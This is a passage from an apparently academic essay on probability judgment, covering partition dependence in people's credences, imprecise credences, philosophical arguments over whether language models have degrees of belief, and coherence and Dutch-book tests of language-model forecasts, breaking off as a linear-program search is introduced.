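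The excess disappeared when there were only two alternatives. Toronto medical students gave the same patient an average 78% chance of surviving the hospital stay or a 21% chance of dying during it, for a total of 99%. The way possibilities were described also affected decisions. In another case, 32% of students who read a list of five possible diagnoses recommended a brain scan, compared with 20% of those who read only that there were many possibilities, "including sinusitis".

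The physicians might have treated being asked about an outcome as evidence for it, assuming that nobody asks about very unlikely outcomes. Redelmeier and colleagues accept that this may contribute, but reply that it would also have pushed the total for two alternatives above 100%, and that the Tel Aviv physicians knew their colleagues were judging other outcomes. They also cite non-medical experiments in which people knew that the experimenter had chosen the hypothesis at random. These experiments are the strongest reply, because a random choice carries no information about the event.

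The probability a person gives can also depend on how many options a question brings to mind, an effect psychologists call partition dependence. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, by Ding and Feldman, gives an example about next week's weather. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day suggests two possibilities, yes and no. Asking whether the hottest day will be Sunday suggests seven, one for each day. A person who knows nothing about the weather and divides her confidence equally would say 1/2 to the first question and 1/7 to the second. Psychologists call this equal share the ignorance prior.

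In Fox and Rottenstreich's original experiments, published in 2003, 19% of answers to yes/no wordings equalled the share based on the full list of options, compared with 49% for wordings that suggested the full list. When the event covered several options on the list, answers averaged 0.61 for the yes/no wordings and 0.72 for those that suggested the full list, so the latter do not simply lower every answer. Ding and Feldman repeated four of the studies with 603 Americans and describe the replication as mostly successful, although the effects were weaker. They found no consistent support for one of the questions or for a study in which people chose between bets.

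Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest that people start from the ignorance prior, which gives each option an equal share, and then adjust too little for what they know. In their five studies, the bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis also showed it. The same bias may explain the Stanford doctors' answers. They gave gastroenteritis 31% on the short list of three options and 16% on the long list of six, close to the equal shares of 33% and 17%. The match could be a coincidence, since they gave "none of the above" 50% on the short list, well above an equal share.

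For the weather question, 1/7 is the better answer for someone who knows nothing, because giving each day 1/2 would make the probabilities of seven mutually exclusive events add up to 3.5. In other cases, no division of the options is obviously right. Suppose a factory makes square tiles with sides of up to 2 metres, and a judge who knows nothing else wants the probability that the next tile has a side of at most 1 metre.

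| What she divides | Equal ranges | Probability of a side of at most 1 metre |
|---|---|---|
| Length of side, in metres | 0–1, 1–2 | 1/2 |
| Area, in square metres | 0–1, 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 | 1/4 |

A tile has a side of at most 1 metre exactly when its area is at most 1 square metre, so the judge has given two probabilities to one event. She can make her probabilities coherent by using only lengths or only areas, but her ignorance gives her no reason to prefer either.

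A person whose answers show partition dependence may still have a stable opinion. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* models people as judging an event by combining mental samples with a prior that treats all the options alike. In a simple version, someone who finds the event in k of n samples and has M options in mind answers (k + 1)/(n + M). If Sunday is the hottest day in 3 of 10 samples, she answers 0.33 with two options in mind and 0.24 with seven. With 300 of 1,000 samples, she answers 0.30 either way. This fits Fox and Clemen's finding that knowledge reduces partition dependence. The model is an example of the noisy-report hypothesis, because the samples come from one source and the wording distorts only the final number.

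### Beliefs as answers to questions

Some philosophers think that the question is part of the belief itself. The standard model represents a person's beliefs as the set of possible worlds she has not ruled out, so two sentences that are true in the same worlds express the same belief. *Belief As Question-Sensitive* (Yalcin, 2018) defends the alternative that people believe things only relative to a question.

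In *Questions in Action*, Hoek (2022) models a question as a partition of the possible worlds into non-overlapping cells, one for each complete answer. In his account, a belief pairs a question with an answer, and it guides a choice only when the choice raises that question. One of his examples is Tom, who can't think of an English word that ends in "mt" but later writes "dreamt" in a letter without difficulty. Tom has an answer to "How do you spell 'dreamt'?" but not to "Which English words end in 'mt'?", although the fact that "dreamt" ends in "mt" bears on both.

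Some inconsistency is understandable on this view. Hoek (2024), in *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, describes Joe, who knows that he has to go to Sarah's birthday party and that her birthday is on Wednesday, but has not connected the two facts. To find out whether he is free on Wednesday evening, he checks his diary, finds nothing and concludes that he is. Joe's beliefs now conflict, but he has not yet faced a question that would make him consider them together.

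Hoek's theory still requires some beliefs to be consistent. One question is part of another if every complete answer to the larger question settles the smaller one. "What month is it?" is part of "What is the date?", so someone who believes that the date is 5 July must also believe that the month is July. Hoek requires this connection because people successfully predict one another's actions from their beliefs, which would be impossible if beliefs affected action only erratically.

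Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal object in *Idle Questions* that these rules still require too much. Chip knows that the security code on his bank card is 107. Every possible code is either prime or not, so "Is the code prime?" is part of "What is the code?", and Hoek's rule requires Chip to believe that the code is prime. By the same reasoning, he must believe every other mathematical fact about 107.

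Kipper and colleagues' second objection uses Hoek's own example of Juliet. She recognizes 6300 as the end of Romeo's number when she sees it on a note, but in a phone booth, after dialling 212-529, she can't recall those last four digits. Another of Hoek's rules lets a person combine an answer to a question with an answer to one of its parts. Juliet has a partial answer to "What is Romeo's number?" and, on Kipper and colleagues' reading, a "yes" to "Does it end in 6300?", which is part of that question. The rule therefore implies that she knows the whole number, which the theory was meant to deny. Kipper and colleagues conclude that Hoek's theory links belief to action too rigidly, and they propose a more general version.

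Credences may not depend on questions in the way that beliefs do. Holguín argues that to think something is to guess that it is the answer to the question at hand, and that this can be rational at any level of credence. Suppose the favourite in a ten-horse race has a 20% chance of winning. Someone who is asked who will win may think that the favourite will, and someone who is asked whether the favourite will win may think that it won't, even though both have a credence of 0.2 that it will. Similarly, Clarke argues in *Assertion, Belief, and Context* that the same mental state can count as a belief in one context and not in another, depending on which alternatives the person is considering. Neither claim implies that the person's probability should also change.

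Even if Hoek's rules extended to credences, they would not allow both answers to the weather question. "Will Sunday be the hottest day?" is part of "Which day will be the hottest?", so a person who gives each day 1/7 would also have to answer 1/7 to the yes/no question. The theory gives even less reason to accept different answers to two wordings that divide the possibilities identically, such as the pair in the last row of the first table. Such differences would count against a stable credence on both Hoek's view and the standard one.

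### Ranges instead of single numbers

A person may also have a belief that no single number expresses, called an imprecise credence. It is a range of probabilities, such as 0.6 to 0.8, or more exactly a set of coherent probability distributions that she cannot choose between on her evidence. Levi (1996), in *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, criticizes a review of research on probability judgment for paying too little attention to this possibility.

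Unlike a single number, a range can distinguish the fair coin from the coin of unknown bias, since the credence in heads is exactly 0.5 for the first and a wide range for the second. Likewise, the judge of the tiles could have a range that includes both 1/4 and 1/2. If she must name one number, she may name different ones on different occasions, even though she has a belief that excludes any value outside the range.

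The standard objection to imprecise credences is that they allow someone to turn down a certain profit. Suppose the analyst's range for a rate cut is 0.6 to 0.8, so her range for no cut is 0.2 to 0.4. Someone offers her a ticket for €0.70 that pays €1 if there is a cut, and then a ticket for €0.25 that pays €1 if there isn't. Each price lies inside the relevant range, so she may refuse both tickets, even though together they cost €0.95 and are certain to pay €1. With any single credence she would buy at least one, because she would want the first if her credence in a cut were above 0.70 and the second if it were below 0.75. Defenders can reply that she should accept the two tickets as a package, which makes a profit under every distribution in her set. This reply works only if she knows about the second offer when she considers the first.

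Bets also help to tell a credence that is a range from a single credence that is noisy. The table compares someone whose credence in a cut is a range with someone whose single credence of 0.7 varies randomly each time she consults it.

| Test | Range from 0.6 to 0.8 | Single value of 0.7 with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Many answers to one question | Stay between 0.6 and 0.8, without having to centre on any value | Scatter around 0.7, with an average that settles there |
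| "Cut" and "no cut" judged together | Sum to 1 if she uses one distribution for both | Sums scatter around 1 if the noise affects each answer separately |
| A €1 ticket on a cut, priced at €0.70 | May refuse both to buy and to sell | Buys on some occasions and sells on others |
| The same ticket at €0.68 | May still refuse both | Buys somewhat more often |

The spread of the answers is the weakest of these tests, because a person with a range may always report its midpoint. The two betting tests are more informative if the person can decline to bet. A slightly better price should be enough to make someone with a noisy single value take the bet, but it need not be enough for someone with a range.

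Any set of answers fits some range, since the range from 0 to 1 excludes nothing. An experimenter therefore has to estimate the limits from some wordings and check whether answers to other wordings stay within them. If answers move predictably towards 1/2 when a question suggests two options and towards 1/7 when it suggests seven, a range alone does not explain the movement, even if it contains every answer. Asking people for a range does not remove this effect, since the lower and upper probabilities people stated in two studies reported in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* also depended on how the question divided the options.

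## Can a machine have degrees of belief?

Tests that distinguish a range from a noisy value work only if there is a credence to measure. We can safely assume the analyst has one, but her language model may have no credence in a rate cut, in which case its 0.70 would not be a report of one, accurate or noisy.

### Keeling and Street's three claims

Keeling and Street conclude that researchers who call a model 70% confident mean it literally. They think it plausible that models have such degrees of belief, or credences, although the evidence is inconclusive. They add that even if models have credences, most statements about those credences could be false, because current methods may not detect them.

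Keeling and Street argue for the literal reading by first noting that researchers back these statements with measurements, which suggests the researchers think there is something to measure. They then reject two other readings. The statements can't be shorthand for token probabilities, because researchers attribute confidence in all sorts of propositions, not only those about which token comes next. The statements also aren't shorthand for numbers that are merely useful. An engineer who only wanted to know how far to trust each answer would be content with calibrated numbers, whatever produced them. But researchers who develop these methods typically say they want honest models, and some warn that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. That warning makes sense only if the model's own confidence could differ from the number it gives. The argument concerns what researchers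 intend, and they could all be mistaken.

Whether they are mistaken depends on what a credence is. Many economists treat credences as a mathematical summary of a person's choices. Keeling and Street think that researchers who study language models mean something stronger, a mental state that helps to cause behaviour, because those researchers rely on reports and answer counts rather than consistent choices. A computer could have such a state if a state counts as a credence because of what it does, whatever it is made of.

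Keeling and Street argue that models have degrees of belief by inference to the best explanation. Some models can move through a simulated environment using commands such as "move left" and then describe its layout. Degrees of confidence about the layout would explain this ability, but so might statistical patterns in language that happen to be enough for the task. Probes trained on a model's internal activations add some support, because they can predict better than chance whether a statement is true. However, if a model had desires whose strength correlated with the truth, a probe could use those to make the same predictions. Even a belief-like state might mark statements only as true or false, without degrees. Keeling and Street set aside what models say about their own confidence, because models learn to imitate human language and would probably talk of being confident whether or not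 they had degrees of belief.

Keeling and Street doubt the method mainly because its results depend on temperature, sampling and wording, as described earlier. Even with the training temperature and samples from the full distribution, there is no clear reason to expect the resulting frequencies to track a credence, since they may reflect only how often similar texts continue with "Yes". Keeling and Street call widespread error "a distinct possibility", which is weaker than calling it likely.

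### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

Economists can elicit a person's credences by offering her bets or by paying her according to her Brier score. A language model can't receive the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. But experimenters can read and edit every number inside a model, and nobody has that kind of access to a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore look for beliefs in the activations and propose four conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

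Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right on subjects where the model should know the truth, such as capital cities. A representation that encodes degrees of confidence should do well on a proper scoring rule. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that seemed to find such a representation and were over 80% accurate on common facts. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, about the same as guessing. The probes had found something that coincided with truth only in the original sentences.

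Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to require accurate beliefs rather than reasonable ones, because accuracy is easier to test and because true beliefs would explain why a model succeeds at its tasks. A model that learned from consistently false texts could fail this condition even if it drew sensible conclusions from them, so requiring reasonable beliefs might seem fairer. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that reasonableness may be the better condition for models trained on specially made data.

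Coherence requires the representation to approximately obey the rules of probability, to cover compound sentences, and to give the same value to sentences with the same meaning. A representation that gave 0.9 to "Seven is larger than two" and 0.4 to "Two is smaller than seven" would fail. Experimenters can test coherence without knowing which sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should sum to 1. But properties other than truth can also meet this condition, such as truth in an imaginary world.

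Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work on every subject. A representation that worked for the sizes of numbers but not for the locations of cities would fail this condition. Marks and Tegmark found signs of failure even within a single subject. The direction in activation space that separates true from false statements about cities seemed to differ between affirmative and negative sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein regard this as weak evidence against uniformity. They also describe the condition as pragmatic, because a model that tracked truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but experimenters would struggle to read them.

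The use condition requires the model to rely on the representation when it works out what to write. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* shows how a probe could be misleading about this, using the example of Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The researchers could use probes to determine from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. But a probe might achieve this by recovering the list of moves from the activations and applying rules that the probe itself had learned, in which case the model might have no representation of the board to use. To rule this out, the researchers edited the activations to encode a different position, and the model's predicted moves changed accordingly.

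For beliefs, it is harder to test whether a model uses a representation, because a belief's effect on behaviour depends on everything else the model is doing. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine an experimenter who shifts a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and then asks the model what to carry in the rain. If the model starts recommending a newspaper instead of an umbrella, that is evidence that it used the representation.

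The four conditions may not distinguish a belief about the world from a representation of what most people would say. Such a representation might be accurate on common facts and fairly coherent and uniform, and it would be useful for predicting text. To tell the two apart, experimenters would need to test the model on statements that most people get wrong, and the model would need good evidence that most people are wrong about them.

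### Behaviour or internal states

Not all philosophers think that belief requires an internal representation. According to interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs and desires if it behaves in complex ways that beliefs and desires best explain. The two come as a package. Someone who carries an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect strong sun and want shade. For credences, the view implies that a model is 70% confident of a rate cut if that credence, together with its other credences and its goals, best predicts what it does. Goldstein and Lederman apply interpretationism to chatbots in *What Does ChatGPT Want?*

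Programs that use language models to write software provide some of the best evidence for this view of machines. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how these programs divide a task into parts, test their code and try again when a plan fails. The programs therefore appear to have beliefs about the code and a desire to finish the job. But the user sets the goal in the prompt, and current programs typically start each session with no memory of earlier ones. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the question open.

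Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske hold that believing a statement requires an internal state that represents it and plays the right causal role. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, divide this requirement into an information condition (the state must reliably carry information about something) and a use condition like Herrmann and Levinstein's. They add that a representation must be able to be wrong. If a state in a frog's brain occurs in response to flies and sometimes to bees, a theory based only on causes implies that the state means "fly or bee" and so is never wrong. Many theories avoid this by appealing to function, holding that the state represents flies because evolution selected it for detecting them. In a language model, training could play the role of evolution.

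Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in an enormous database. Interpretationism seems to imply that this machine has beliefs if its behaviour is rich enough, but a representationalist can deny this, because no state inside the machine stands for anything the conversation is about. Millière and Buckner note that language models are not literally machines of this kind, since they produce text that does not occur in their training data and can memorize only a limited amount.

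An experiment by Shai and colleagues, which Goldstein and Levinstein recount, comes closest to finding an internal credence. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences generated by a process with hidden states. The activations came to encode the probability of each hidden state given the sequence so far, in a pattern that matched the theoretical predictions for an ideal observer. This partly answers Keeling and Street's doubt about whether models represent degrees of confidence. But the hidden state determined the probabilities of the next tokens, so tracking it was the best way to predict them. By contrast, a model could predict much of what people write about the European Central Bank without having a probability for the bank's decision.

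In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers wants researchers to explain AI systems through their attitudes to propositions, including subjective probabilities, and eventually to log these attitudes as a system runs. Such a log would be the most direct evidence of whether the analyst's model had a credence before she asked her question.

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to machine belief, since a slightly different prompt can lead to very different behaviour. This is a problem for both views, because neither an internal state nor a pattern of behaviour seems to be a belief if it changes with every rewording. They suggest two replies. One is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs. Different answers across conversations would then be like disagreements between people, but nothing would count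 as the model's own credence. The other is that the model has stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that its statements sometimes depart from its beliefs. This is a version of the noisy-report hypothesis, so it is credible only if the departures follow a pattern.

### Are the outputs about the world, and do they mean anything?

A simple sceptical argument is that a model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.56 is assigning that probability to a word, not to a fact. Murray Shanahan wrote of a basic language model that "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction", and concluded that it doesn't really know anything.

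Millière and Buckner call this kind of inference the "redescription fallacy", because it treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. It also overlooks the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Herrmann and Levinstein make the same point about people, who track the truth in some areas even though evolution shaped them for reproduction. Predicting the next word of a physics textbook may likewise be easier for a system that represents some physics. These replies show that a text predictor could have beliefs, but not that the probability of "Yes" is one of them, so the sceptics are still right about that number.

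Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, also question whether a model's written number means anything. If Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, her intention determines whether she has mentioned an animal or a piece of sports equipment, even if her listeners can all see a cricket bat. Hattangadi and Schoubye argue that every expression needs such intentions to have a meaning, because any string of characters could have countless interpretations. They think that language models lack these intentions, so a model's "0.70" means nothing until a reader gives it a meaning, as a reader could with an ant's trail that happened to spell out a sentence.

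Hattangadi and Schoubye offer several reasons for denying that models have the right intentions. The software that divides text into tokens is designed for efficiency, so many tokens are not units of meaning. The same type of network can process images or proteins, and nothing in its vectors indicates that they stand for language. Training rewards only the prediction of tokens, so if a model has any beliefs, they are about correlations between tokens. They also imagine a community whose language has the same syntax and statistics as English but entirely different meanings. A model trained on its texts would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on English, so the meanings seem to make no difference to the model.

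One of their supporting claims is that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whatever the word means. That is true of the initial vector, but, as Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each layer then updates the vector with information from the surrounding text, so the vectors for "bat" in a sentence about caves and in one about cricket can come to differ.

Other philosophers deny that speakers need such specific intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen describe Lucy, who has read one thing about the mathematician Peano, which is false, and repeats it to her teacher. She still refers to Peano, because she learned the name from a community that uses it for him. They argue that a model could refer in the same way. Hattangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do, since someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not referring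 to the emperor. But if meaning does depend on a word's history, the imaginary language is less of a problem, because two models with identical weights could mean different things if their training texts had different histories.

Meaningless outputs wouldn't rule out beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a person who reads French aloud without understanding it has plenty of beliefs, even if her French sentences don't express them. The claim that a model's beliefs could only be about tokens therefore matters more to the question of credence than the claim about meaning, and researchers can test the claim about tokens by looking inside models. Hattangadi and Schoubye describe an implicit belief as a system of internal units that correspond to things and vary systematically with them. Gurnee and Tegmark found that the activations of Llama-2, a model trained only on text, encode where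 places are and when events happened. This fits the description fairly well, although Hattangadi and Schoubye would also want evidence that such states explain what the model writes.

### Sampling and ideal rationality

Simon Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that next-word prediction itself prevents perfect rationality. A model generates words according to how probable they are as continuations, which makes its reported probabilities incoherent and open to a Dutch book.

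To see how sampling has this effect, suppose the analyst asks about a cut and about no cut in separate runs, and the model's answers have the following probabilities.

| Answer for "cut" | Answer for "no cut" | Probability of each answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 0.35 | 25% |

The averages, 0.70 and 0.30, are coherent. But the two runs are independent, so a pair of answers sums to 1 only 37.5% of the time. Any other pair exposes the model to a guaranteed loss, either from buying bets at prices that sum to more than 1 or from selling them at prices that sum to less.

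Asking both questions in one run may help, because the second answer can take account of the first, but it can't remove the risk completely, since softmax gives every token a probability above zero. Always picking the most probable token avoids the randomness, but the repeated answers may still be incoherent.

People don't meet the standard of ideal rationality either. In the example, the sum is off by 0.05 in half of all pairs and by 0.10 in an eighth of them. These errors are far smaller than that of the Tel Aviv physicians, whose averages added up to 164%. Herrmann and Levinstein require only approximate coherence, so errors of this size would not disqualify a model from having beliefs. Keeling and Street note that people, too, may be disposed to report only something close to their credence.

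The argument does matter if the system acts on the numbers it samples, because the noise then affects its choices as well as its reports. An interpretationist could still attribute a credence of 0.70 to a system whose bets varied a little around that value. If the bets varied widely, no single credence would predict them well.

### What each position would accept as evidence

None of these positions treats the 0.70 that the model wrote as sufficient evidence of a credence.

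| Position | Measurement it would accept |
|---|---|
| Keeling and Street | A result from a method that there is independent reason to think tracks credences |
| Herrmann and Levinstein | An internal representation that largely meets all four conditions |
| Interpretationism | Bets and other choices, in many situations, that one set of credences and goals predicts |
| Representationalism | An internal state that carries information about the event, guides the output and can be wrong |
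| Hattangadi and Schoubye | Internal states that correspond to things in the world and explain what the model writes |
| Goldstein, for ideal rationality | Exact coherence in every run, which sampled text cannot guarantee |

A model's answers alone can be evidence against a stable credence. If its answers to equivalent questions differ in ways that no consistent distortion explains, an interpretationist who looks only at those answers has no single credence to attribute to it. A representationalist could argue that an internal state stays the same while the answers vary, but would have to explain why that state has so little influence on what the model writes.

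## Do a model's answers to related questions obey the rules of probability?

An experimenter can check for mistakes using only a model's answers, because the rules of probability limit which probabilities related events can have together. If the answers break those rules, at least one is wrong, even if the experimenter doesn't know which one or what eventually happened. The answers then can't all be accurate reports of coherent credences.

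### De Finetti's theorem

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical forecaster who gives the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance each of winning the 2024 US presidential election. If each probability is the price of a ticket that pays $1 if that party wins, a bettor can sell the forecaster one ticket on each party and collect $1.20. At most one party can win, so the bettor owes at most $1 and makes a profit whatever happens.

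| Result | Bettor collects | Bettor pays out | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Democrats win | $1.20 | $1.00 | $0.20 |
| The Republicans win | $1.20 | $1.00 | $0.20 |
| Anyone else wins | $1.20 | $0 | $1.20 |

If a forecaster gives each of two candidates a 40% chance of winning, the probabilities are coherent as long as someone else could win, because the remaining 20% can go to the other candidates. If no one else could win, the probabilities are incoherent. At those odds, a ticket that pays $1 if a given candidate wins would cost $0.40, so a bettor could buy one for each candidate for $0.80 in total and be certain of receiving $1.

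In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) sets out the general result, which de Finetti published in 1937. For a finite set of events, stated probabilities allow no Dutch book if and only if a single probability distribution could produce them all.

One half of the theorem is easy to prove. If all the prices come from a single probability distribution, each ticket is worth its price on average under that distribution. Any combination of bets then has an average profit of zero, so it can't make a profit in every outcome.

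For the other half, write each outcome as a list of ones and zeros that records which events happen. In the election these lists are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The coherent pairs of prices are the weighted averages of these lists, and they fill a triangle on a graph. The point (0.6, 0.6) lies outside the triangle, beyond the side where the two prices sum to 1. Whenever a point lies outside such a shape, a flat boundary separates the point from the shape, and the boundary's direction determines stakes that guarantee the bettor a profit. Here the boundary gives the two prices equal weight, so the bettor sells the same number of tickets on each party.

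Andrews points out that if a full search for Dutch books finds none, no other test of the same answers can show that they are incoherent. Checking only that the probabilities of an event and its negation sum to 1 is not enough, because the answers may conflict in other ways.

### The objection that a model never agreed to bet

A language model has no money and has not offered to trade at the probabilities it writes, so it loses no money if they are incoherent. Neither does a person who states incoherent probabilities but turns down every bet. If lost money were the only problem with incoherence, incoherence would not matter for a model.

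But incoherence also reduces accuracy. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends an earlier result that replacing incoherent probabilities with the nearest coherent ones lowers the total squared error in every possible outcome. In the election example, the nearest coherent pair is 0.5 and 0.5.

| Result | Squared error of 0.6 and 0.6 | Squared error of 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
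| One of the two parties wins | 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |
| Neither wins | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |

The forecaster can therefore know before the election that another pair of numbers will be more accurate. This matters to anyone who relies on her numbers, even if she never bets. But the guaranteed improvement is small, and 50% may still be a poor forecast for either party.

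### Early tests on chess and forecasts

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than people do. Its evaluation of a position runs from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. If White takes Black's position and Black takes White's, the player to move faces the same problem, so the evaluation should stay the same. In 400,000 positions from a database of games, the evaluation changed by more than 0.05 in 0.4% of cases and by more than 0.25 in 0.01%.

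The engine did worse on 200,000 random positions without pawns, where rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game. The evaluation changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of these positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. The engine ran without randomness, so chance does not explain the differences. Increasing the amount of search eightfold reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

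Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for forecasts. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if the score exceeded 0.2, for example if the probabilities of an event and its negation summed to more than 1.2 or less than 0.8.

| Check | Strong violations, GPT-3.5 | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation sum to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrases get the same answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
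| Forecasts of sports records and running totals move in only one direction over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Random variation accounts for less than 20% of the strong violations, according to an estimate made by asking identical questions four times. When GPT-4 was told to write down the opposite of each question and answer both, strong violations on negations fell to 2.9%, but those on paraphrases rose to 17.3%. The instruction seems to have made answers to opposite questions more consistent without making the forecasts more consistent in general.

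Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, looked for a pattern in such errors. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England in 2025. They then combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, including these two:

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

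The first sum adds two probabilities and subtracts two, while the second adds two and subtracts one. When people estimate these probabilities, the first sum averages close to zero and the second averages above zero. The excess doubles when a sum adds two more terms than it subtracts. All four models' errors followed the same pattern. Larger models made smaller errors, but no model's answers fully obeyed the rules of probability.

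Zhu and Griffiths explain the pattern with the Bayesian Sampler, an earlier version of the Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler, which also combines mental samples with a prior. If θ is a person's underlying probability for an event, N the number of samples she draws and β the strength of a prior that pulls every answer towards one half, her average answer is

(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

The table shows the result for 10 samples and a β of 1.

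| Event | Underlying probability | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| B without A | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| A or B | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The two parts now sum to 0.75, although the whole gets 0.67. Random variation between samples would cancel out over many answers, but the pull towards one half doesn't. It adds the constant β/(N + 2β), here 0.083, to every average answer. The second sum above adds this constant twice and subtracts it once, so 0.083 remains, whereas the constants cancel in the first sum. The pull also cancels for an event and its negation, since underlying probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.67 and 0.33, which still sum to 1. A negation check would therefore miss this distortion on average.

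If the Bayesian Sampler correctly described a language model, anyone who knew N and β could recover coherent credences from the model's average answers, as the noisy-report hypothesis predicts. Zhu and Griffiths's results do not establish this. Zhu and Griffiths concede that the data fit a rival theory about as well, one with no prior and with noise that corrupts the samples. They also average over the 24 pairs, which can show a common shift but not whether each pair becomes coherent after correction. Their argument that next-word prediction resembles the Bayesian Sampler assumes that the model has an underlying probability and reports it truthfully.

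### Ten checks and an attempt to repair forecasts

Fluri and colleagues used a different measure for each check, which made the results hard to compare. Paleka and colleagues replaced these with one measure, the profit that a trader can guarantee in a market whose opening prices are the model's forecasts. A trader who moves a price from q to p receives ln p − ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − q) if it does not.

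Suppose that only the Democrats or the Republicans can win and that both open at a price of 0.6. A trader who moves both prices to 0.5 loses 0.182 on the winning party and gains 0.223 on the losing one, making a profit of 0.041 whichever party wins. If a model gives an event and its negation probabilities of 0.50 and 0.60, the profit is 0.010. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the profit is at least 0.01. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also add up to a total that is 0.1 away from 1, but they allow a profit of 0.057 because the measure gives more weight to differences near 0 and 1.

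They applied ten checks to forecasters built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's early reasoning models, asking each question in a separate query. The questions came from prediction platforms and news articles, and all concerned events after the models' training data ended. The table shows six of the checks. The correlations are between the forecasters' average violations and their Brier scores, so a positive value means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

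| Check | Failures by o1-mini, platform questions | Correlation, platform questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrases get the same answer | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| If A implies B, P(A) is at most P(B) | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P(A and B) lies within the limits that P(A) and P(B) set | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
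| P(A) equals its average over B and not B | 47% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

Over all ten checks, the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score was 0.62 on platform questions and 0.49 on news questions. Paleka and colleagues warn that they tested few forecasters and that better models may be better at both forecasting and staying consistent. Their own comparison supports this warning, because the models' error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, only slightly lower than the correlations for inconsistency. A second measure of inconsistency, based on a statistical test, correlated more strongly, at 0.85 and 0.66.

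If consistent forecasters are more accurate, making a forecaster consistent might improve its accuracy. Paleka and colleagues built a program that asks GPT-4o-mini a question and a related one, then replaces both answers with the prices the trader would choose. If the model gives an event a probability of 0.50 and its negation 0.60, the program changes these to about 0.45 and 0.55. The program can also repeat the process on its corrected answers, and the researchers did this up to four times.

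Forecasts became more consistent on the checks the program used, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. This is compatible with the result that coherent probabilities have a lower squared error, because that result concerns the total for all the related questions. In the example, if the event happens, the correction raises the squared error on the original question from 0.25 to about 0.30 and lowers the error on its negation from 0.36 to about 0.30. The total falls slightly, but a user who asked only the original question gets a worse forecast.

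### Fifteen models and 14 questions about a stock

Each of these checks examines only a few answers at a time. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) search for the best Dutch book against a whole set of answers. They drew 100 stock-days, two stocks on each of 50 dates between August and December 2025. For each, they showed a model the stock's daily returns over the previous 60 trading days, without naming the company, and asked about the next day's return.

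They divided returns by the stock's standard deviation over those 60 days, called the result z, and sorted it into four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. Any combination of ranges is an event, which gives 14 events after excluding the impossible and certain ones. They asked each question in a new session with no access to the other questions or answers, as if different users had asked them. The model had to answer to four decimal places.

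The search for a Dutch book is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers can solve exactly. It has four steps.

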